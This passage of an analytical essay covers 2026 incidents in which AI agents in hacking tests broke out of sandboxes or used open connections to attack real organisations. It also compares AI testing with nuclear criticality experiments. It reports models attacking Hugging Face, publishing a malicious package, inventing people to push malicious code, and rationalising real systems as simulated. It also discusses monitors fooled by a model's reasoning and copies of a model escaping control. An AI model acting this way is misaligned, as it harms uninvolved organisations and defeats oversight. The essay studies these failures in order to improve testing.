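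Better instructions might also have helped. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall by a factor of more than 100. An instruction to leave other systems alone should not make a model much worse at attacking the program it has been given, though developers would need to check this. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly it set the limits.

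The time limit is harder to change without affecting the measurement. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the message board, but a shorter limit might have hidden what the models could do. If a developer needs to let agents work for a very long time on nearly impossible tasks, it has to rely more on isolation and on people ready to stop the test.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and blocked everyone from running it. By 25 July it had halted all use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company had delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

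The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a major change from 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute. At that rate, agents could take about 150 more actions in half an hour while staff were deciding. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end a test if nobody responded to an alert.

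OpenAI is also putting high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls, so that agents cannot reach the internet by getting past only one. It is training models to recognise broken tasks and to stop or ask for help. New rules will clarify who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. A clear restart rule might have made a difference on 7 July if it had required someone to ask why agents had taken over the server as well as how to repair it.

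### What observers concluded

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports his view that a capable model whose goals differ from its developers' intentions can already do harm during training or internal tests. METR had similarly warned in a February 2025 report on GPT-4.5, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that testing a model before release does not address the risks of using it inside the company.

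The July incident strongly supports Hobbhahn's point. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a stricter release decision would not have prevented the attack. His argument also implies that developers should test models earlier, during training, but those tests can still cause harm and need the same protection.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help, but it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. The July agents found flaws that OpenAI did not know about. But the incident is weak evidence that isolation cannot work, because OpenAI had several warnings, including an alert that it traced to the right test two weeks before the intrusion.

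According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The accident may have been better evidence of that ability than the models' ExploitGym scores.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" but argues that it needs such tests to choose the right safeguards. It also expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. This is a good reason to test, because if a developer releases a model without knowing how well it can hack, users may discover its abilities by attacking real companies.

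The argument is less convincing for this run. The research model was not going to customers, so OpenAI had no urgent need to decide on release safeguards. It could have kept the test closed after the July outage until it understood what the agents had been doing.

METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of incidents like this one. Its own investigation with Redwood focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so the best evidence about OpenAI's decision of 27 June comes from OpenAI itself. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences.

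In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, and to report certain serious events. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the reporting duty excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", possibly because the draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack. As written, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the attack, and it would not cover the break-ins during tests that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks.

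## Cyber tests at other AI developers that reached real systems, 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own hacking tests had reached the internet. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Meta confirmed a similar break-in in August, and Google confirmed one in September. The models in these incidents used internet connections that the testers had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had found a way out of a closed sandbox.

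### Four incidents at Anthropic

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The exercises were actually connected to the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blames this on a misunderstanding between the two companies.

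Anthropic describes the earliest incident, from January 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer do the task and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

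Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the exercise. In July Anthropic called this the most serious of the first three incidents, because the model had reached several hundred rows of the company's live data.

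Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One of them exposed its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

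The fourth case involved a research model that Anthropic uses internally. The target machine was set to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down while the model was still working. The model searched for the target elsewhere, decided the internet it had found was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

### Exercises that did not match their description

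Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. Like Alexander Zakharov, who copied down the wrong diameter before the 1997 accident at Sarov, they were relying on a false description of their own equipment. Checking the connections before each test could have revealed the mistake, but the check would have had to cover every machine in the exercise, because in at least one test the open connection ran through the target machines.

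The false description also affected the models. A model that believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat everything it finds as part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

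The exercises had other faults. In two of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere only after its target became unreachable. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was down. A working way to quit might have prevented that incident, and probably the one in January.

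Meta and Google had trouble with the same supplier, Irregular. A Meta spokesperson confirmed in early August that the company's model had broken into another company's systems, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, quotes Meta's explanation that a "misconfiguration" in one of Irregular's tests had let the model reach the internet.

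In May, during another Irregular test, a Google Gemini model entered three websites that it took to be part of the exercise, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The model reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

The public learned of the Google case only in September, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping it quiet for months. It is unclear when anyone first understood what had happened. If Google or Irregular did know in May, warning other developers could have led Anthropic to check its own exercises two months sooner.

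Irregular has argued that the problems its tests uncovered only show the need for rigorous testing, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. The tests did reveal how models behave when they reach real systems, but by accident and to the detriment of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

### How the models treated the evidence

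The open connection let the models reach real systems, but it does not explain why they kept attacking them. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had "arguably reasonably" taken their surroundings for a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. It now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were recklessly willing to cause harm to finish a task.

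The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from its surroundings, in isolation. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems, while the model had clearly identified only 1% as real during the run.

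This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies saw each result without the earlier context, so the false statement about internet access could not mislead them. Anthropic also asked them directly whether the result was real, which the model in the run often did not consider.

A second experiment is harder to explain as misplaced trust. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It dropped its original route only when it was told outright, in a line of output, that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

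A direct reminder to leave other systems alone worked better. It stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model kept interacting with the company's site in about two thirds of replays. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

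In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped on its own. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Models can act recklessly even when testers know about the internet connection, as happened in Britain. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and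 AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had also mistakenly given the agent faulty instructions in some runs, which led it to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were still in a fictional test.

### Why the break-ins went unnoticed

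The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The first full search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1% of those runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Looking for internet traffic would have been easier, because there should have been none.

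Anthropic began that search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found the first three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of records that included the January incident. Anthropic found these records in August while collecting material for METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records from tests and training and found no other case as serious.

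Automated monitoring might not have caught the Mythos 5 run. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the record of the run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. After Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can evidently repeat the model's mistakes, so it also needs to assess the actions without the reasoning.

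AISI noticed its incident much sooner. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. A monitor for the test itself might have eliminated most of the three-day delay.

### The setup error in the UK's December test

A badly configured test can also give a misleading result without harming anyone outside the test. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The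 older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model more access than AISI intended. AISI also chose to run the test with the safeguards off and no security team defending the network, so readers can allow for those two conditions when they interpret the score. The extra access is harder to allow for, because the 12 successes do not show how often the model would have succeeded without it. AISI could find out by repeating the runs from the intended starting point.

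The comparison between the models is more reliable, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, because it failed anyway. The newer models are therefore still likely to be much better at this kind of attack.

The December error made the models look more capable than they may be, which is a safer mistake than underestimating them when a developer is choosing safeguards. The faults in Anthropic's exercises could have made models look less capable. If a target shuts down halfway through a run, a model that could have broken into it gets the same score as one that could not.

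### What the organisations changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules. Testers should keep exercises off the internet by default and check this before every evaluation. They should state which systems the model may attack, and use a monitor that alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes beyond those systems. Before the evaluation, they should also ask the model to try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access.

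Another rule is to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. This would be difficult for a test like ExploitGym, which has 198 unsolved tasks.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape or to use an unexpected internet connection. It says the system reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it designed the system after seeing them, so catching that behaviour is a fairly easy test. The company also agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential records.

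AISI now requires its staff to justify giving a model internet access. It also announced finer network controls, monitoring during tests, and extra checks that tasks are solvable. The head start in the December test suggests that setup errors are still hard to catch. Meta promised to report on its investigation, and Irregular said it would publish a white paper.

Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a legitimate barrier stops it. Anthropic chose the version without this training because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. It now calls leaving out the extra training a mistake.

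Newer models behave better, but not reliably. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its rules, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so their figures do not show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

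## Whether the nuclear precedent applies to AI tests

A plutonium core and a model that can hack have almost nothing in common as objects. The case for learning from Los Alamos rests on a resemblance in how people measure them, and it has five premises:

1. Nobody can calculate accurately enough where the dangerous threshold lies.
2. People who need to know must therefore approach it.
3. The approach itself can take them across it.
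4. The way they approach it determines who gets hurt when that happens.
5. Tests of dangerous AI abilities resemble criticality experiments in all these respects.

If the premises are true, testers should plan each test as though it will cross the threshold, and arrange it so that nobody is hurt if it does. It does not follow that they should stop testing or that they can remove all the risk.

### Objections to the premises

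The first premise largely no longer holds for physicists. By 1985 a computer model could calculate k for a critical uranium assembly to within a thousandth of its true value, and AI research might mature in the same way. Developers can already forecast fairly well how well a new model will predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use this measure to forecast a model's strength after the first stage of its training.

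But a developer can't determine from a forecast of general strength whether the model will be able to take over a company's network. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls the company's large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise its researchers. He also says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training and probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Nuclear calculations became reliable partly because decades of critical experiments supplied the data, and AI developers are still near the beginning of that process.

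A better objection is that safety may not require an exact threshold. Before the Trinity test, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen. They made pessimistic assumptions and still found that the hot air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion could supply it, which was enough to rule out the disaster. Developers can argue the same way about weak models, since a model that can't write a working program can't hack a bank. For strong models, they would have to rule out every route to harm. The physicists could rule out a runaway reaction because they knew how hot gas loses energy, but nobody knows as much about what a model might do with a computer.

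A simpler objection to the second premise is that people can decide not to approach the threshold. Daghlian could have waited until morning, and Slotin was demonstrating something the laboratory already knew. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that did most of the damage in July 2026. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, though he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. That is a reason to build the models, but there is a separate and stronger reason to test a model once it exists. An unmeasured plutonium core is harmless if it is stored properly, whereas a model released without testing still has all its abilities, and some customers will look for them.

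This reply also exposes a weakness in the analogy. In a criticality experiment, the crew takes measurements while it assembles the dangerous object, but a model acquires most of its abilities during training, before the final tests begin. A developer that tests only the finished model is like a crew that adds all its plutonium and then looks at the neutron count. To get a warning it can act on, the developer has to test during training and be willing to stop training because of the results.

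One objection to the third premise is that the 2026 accidents were failures of containment. Somebody left an internet connection open, and the models used it. No one has shown that the models had just crossed a threshold of ability. The objection is fair, but a core's k also depends on its surroundings. In the same way, the danger in an AI test depends on the model, its connections, its instructions and the time it has. Testers who have measured a model in a closed sandbox know little about what it will do on the open internet.

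In a well-sealed test, a model can demonstrate a dangerous ability without harming anyone. The physicists had no such opportunity, because plutonium that goes above prompt critical releases radiation whatever the experimenters do.

That means a lot depends on the seal. The best objection to the fourth premise is that a capable model may attack the seal, whereas nuclear material can't look for ways through concrete. Even so, the method of testing made a large difference in 2026. The British institute that was monitoring its network noticed its agents' misconduct within three days, while Anthropic's first break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. A model also can't attack an outside company during a fully disconnected test, although such a test can only measure abilities that don't need the internet.

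The first four premises therefore hold in a weaker form. The fifth is the most doubtful, because plutonium and AI models differ in several ways that affect how useful the old precautions are.

### Perplexity as a substitute for k

Experimenters can describe the effect of every change to a critical assembly with one quantity, k, and they know beforehand that the plot of 1/M reaches zero at criticality.

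In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure for AI. Perplexity is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text.

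In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that developers should compare these scores and use them in shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which is about as far below the mathematics model as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5.

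This looks like Fermi's extrapolation, but it has no fixed end point. Log-perplexity would reach zero only if a model predicted every word with certainty, which is impossible for ordinary text. Dangerous abilities appear at some score above zero, and so far developers have found out which score by building the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki's range is a prediction of sorts, but "transformative" is too vague for testers to know what to prepare for.

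On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a proposal. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

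Like a criticality experiment, this procedure moves in steps, with a measurement and a decision between them. But a nuclear crew knows roughly how far away the critical point is, while Altman and Brockman, as Constantin notes, do not say where the first limit should be. They also don't say who would check that developers were complying, or what would happen to one that wasn't.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's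 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Perplexity is like a neutron counter that responds to added plutonium but ignores the reflector. With such a counter, Daghlian could have stacked all his bricks without the reading changing. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the company's progress in that period.

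The second drawback Kaplan sees, according to 凤凰网科技, is that developers could cheat by adjusting their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as strong. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating by mistake, which supports his concern.

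Mowshowitz writes that scores may not be comparable between companies, because companies divide text into different units and use different data. He still finds the measure useful for tracking successive models from the same company. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural quantity to set limits on.

A cap on perplexity might slow progress even if models could still improve in other ways. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared freely downloadable models with equal perplexity. Their scores on a general index of ability rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result fully applies to those companies, and a real cap would give them a reason to work harder on whatever it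 didn't restrict.

Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss, according to 凤凰网科技: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the closest to a multiplication factor. Suppose each advance in AI helps to produce another r times as large. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the first advance, the same sum as for neutrons. At r = 0.5, feedback doubles the effect of each advance. At r = 1 or above, the sum has no limit.

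This is an idealisation, because progress in AI has no natural unit, r would change from year to year, and researchers and computing power contribute as well as models. A neutron detector measures the chain reaction directly, but no instrument shows how much of a company's progress came from its previous model. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of developing new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

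*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic, as a precaution against this feedback, will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is somewhat like delayed neutrons, because it lengthens each generation. But delayed neutrons can make a generation in uranium metal millions of times longer. If a company took three months to get from one model to the next, two more weeks would lengthen the cycle by only about 15%, so the wait is useful mainly as time for testing.

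### Models that recognise a test

Plutonium behaves the same way whether or not anyone measures it, so better counters would have solved the problem at Vinca in 1958. But if a model recognises a test, it may act more cautiously than it would with real users, or score lower than it could.

Repeating the test would be a weak check, since the model could recognise the second test as easily as the first. Similarly, two people calculated the Jemima stack in 1952 and both got the wrong answer, so each result appeared to confirm the other.

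OpenAI has mainly responded by monitoring the reasoning that models write down as they work. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, and he worries that this will gradually teach models to make their reasoning look acceptable.

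He hopes to train monitors that read the activity inside the model's network as well. Such a monitor would be closer to a neutron counter, because it would not depend on what the model wrote. Perplexity may have a similar advantage. A company could manipulate the score, as Kaplan warns, but a model that has only been pretrained has had little training in pursuing goals and is probably less likely to spoil its own result.

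AI testers have to choose between two errors, a choice physicists never faced. In the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because they took them for part of an exercise. Testers who tell a model that everything around it is simulated may therefore see more reckless behaviour than they otherwise would, and they remove one reason for the model to hold back if its actions reach real systems. If testers instead make the test look completely real, a cautious model may refuse to show what it can do.

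But a model, unlike plutonium, can hold back from harmful actions. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the July attack. Pachocki adds that those that took part ignored other limits but still did not try to deceive people into helping them. If developers could make such restraint reliable, they would have a kind of protection that no nuclear laboratory had. At present it varies too much between models and situations to replace containment.

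### Who an accident reaches

A burst of fission in bare metal soon ends by itself, but hacking has no similar built-in limit. A successful step often makes the next one easier, because stolen credentials give access to more systems. An attack ends when the model stops or reaches its time limit, or when somebody intervenes.

The people harmed also differ. Daghlian and Slotin received the largest doses in their own accidents, and everyone else they exposed was in the same room. In 2026 the testers were unharmed, while the organisations whose systems the models entered did not know that a test was under way. Slotin's colleagues had a strong personal reason to question his method, even if they didn't act on it. AI testers have a weaker incentive, since they risk embarrassment, legal trouble or losing their jobs. Outside review is therefore more important for AI tests than it was for critical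 experiments.

A model copied outside its developer's control would be a much worse accident. Los Alamos eliminated the core that had irradiated Daghlian and Slotin by melting it down, but a model's weights are a file, and deleting the original does not delete copies on other computers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. In the incidents that the companies disclosed, the models apparently stayed on computers their developers controlled, so the developers could still switch them off. They could not do that to a model that had copied itself to computers outside their control.

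Distance was the most dependable protection at Los Alamos because crews could calculate its effect. But an internet connection makes a server on another continent as easy to reach as one in the next room.

The usual substitute for distance is several layers of network controls. Their combined strength is hard to calculate, because one unknown flaw might defeat all of them. Physically disconnecting the test is closer to distance. Where the test needs a connection, developers could slow the model down. In the half hour that OpenAI now allows staff to assess a serious alert, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have taken about 150 actions. A limit of one action a minute would have reduced that to 30. The limit would also make the test five times as long. Running more agents at once would avoid the delay, but it would raise the number of actions again.

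### Understanding in advance or learning from accidents

Yudkowsky and Soares think the nuclear precedent is a reason to stop. Chicago Pile-1 stood in the middle of a city, without a containment building, inspectors or a thick rulebook. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* attributes its safety to Fermi's understanding of chain reactions. He knew the threshold for prompt criticality and stayed well below it.

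In the essay's hypothetical version of the same pile, nobody present knows why the bricks grow warm, so certified operators and a safety handbook would not help much. One character argues that stacking more bricks must be acceptable because scientists can't agree where the danger begins. The other replies that their disagreement is a reason to stop until they understand the bricks. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI developers are in the same position as the people at this pile.

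They admit that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb released about three times the expected energy because its designers had thought one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. A similar surprise in 1942 might have contaminated Chicago, but it could not have wiped out humanity. They think superhuman AI could, so they are much less willing to accept a gamble like Fermi's.

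The history only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Fermi could not work out the right size for the pile from his understanding alone, so he also needed counters and cadmium. But he knew from theory what to count and what it meant when the plotted line approached zero. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI testers, though they can measure many abilities, have no theory for identifying which measurement gives warning of a disaster.

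Slotin died despite understanding the experiment, while later crews at Los Alamos survived serious mistakes because they were a quarter of a mile from the assembly.

The opposing view is that Los Alamos shows how people learn from accidents they survive. No American has died in a critical experiment since Slotin, and the later accidents led to better rules. AI developers have also changed their procedures since July 2026. Pachocki's plan depends on such learning, because he wants researchers to build the case for safety step by step as models become more capable, and to hold back when they lack confidence.

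Learning from accidents has limits. Los Alamos kept working by hand after Daghlian's death, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding that someone had taken control of its server. People also have to notice an accident before they can learn from it. Plutonium's properties don't change, so a rule from 1951 still works, but next year's AI model may be able to escape a sandbox that contained this year's.

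The nuclear precedent is hardest to apply to accidents that nobody would survive or that nobody could reverse. Before testing a bomb, Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and made every assumption err towards ignition. It used trial and error for other experiments, choosing between the two methods according to how bad an accident could be.

The experience of Los Alamos after 1946 is the better guide for tests of current models, because the developers were able to stop the models and most of the damage was reversible. The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares grows stronger as models become more capable, and at some point testers could no longer count on a second chance. Nobody can calculate where that point is, so the first premise applies here too, with much higher stakes.

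### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four groups by subject: the technology's early development, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this literature is about weapons, treaties and rivalry between states. The group on safety regulation is the closest to laboratory accidents, and she describes it as relatively new.

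In the literature she reviewed, Hatz repeatedly found the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, it develops very fast, private companies dominate it, outsiders find it hard to inspect, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Her main finding is that the comparison can still be useful. People can use it to find concepts to work with, to learn from policies that failed, and to discuss ambitious proposals more easily. She also counts it as a lesson to discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

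This defence is reasonable but rather generous, because almost any analogy will pass if similarities and differences both count in its favour. A harder test is whether the analogy produces advice that would have changed what happened, and some of the work in her fourth group passes it. Ortega, for example, studied how the nuclear and aviation industries report incidents, and recommends that AI developers decide beforehand which events they must report. Such a rule could have revealed the Google break-in months earlier, and it would fill the gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which exempts events during structured testing.

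The comparison with criticality experiments also avoids some of the usual objections to nuclear analogies, because a developer can check a sandbox for open connections without a treaty or a way to inspect a rival country's computers. The role of private companies remains a difference. Los Alamos could halt its experiments after Slotin's accident without losing customers to a competitor. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the company said this came "at a real competitive cost".

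### Applying the criticality rules

Developers have already adopted parts of several nuclear rules, usually after something went wrong. The September pause was OpenAI's second in two months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was pausing frontier training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Without them, each company decides how surprising an event must be to justify slowing or stopping.

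Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work. Anthropic took this precaution without waiting for a specific security incident, which is close to the Chelyabinsk-70 rule that every unmeasured system is treated as critical until somebody shows otherwise.

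That rule is harder to apply to AI than it sounds. A crew can measure an assembly and find that it is safely below critical, but a low score on a hacking test may mean that the model can't hack, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that the model held back. Daily shutdown tests are easier to copy, but they would need to cover more than the program running the model. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI would also have had to cancel stolen credentials, warn the companies that owned them, and remove whatever the agents had left on other people's servers.

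| Criticality rule | Closest form in AI testing | Has any developer adopted it? | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict before each step | Forecast a model's dangerous abilities before the next stage of training, then compare the forecast with test results | In part. Developers forecast loss, but they have not shown that they can forecast which abilities will appear | No known score marks the point of danger, and loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning |
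| Stop on surprise | Pause the test or training run until someone can explain the unexpected behaviour | In part. OpenAI pauses for its most serious alerts unless staff can dismiss them within 30 minutes, and it has twice paused frontier training | Hacking tests produce alarming activity even when they go well, and a company that pauses may lose ground to competitors |
| Treat the unmeasured as dangerous | Apply full isolation and monitoring to a new model from early in its training | In part. OpenAI monitors tool use in tests and reinforcement learning for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve others | A low score does not prove that an ability is absent, so it is unclear when the precautions can end |
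| Verify the apparatus | Before every run, check the network connections, the instructions and whether the task is solvable | Yes, as a rule at Anthropic since the 2026 incidents | Software has many more hidden routes than a hydraulic lift, and models have found flaws that their testers did not know about |
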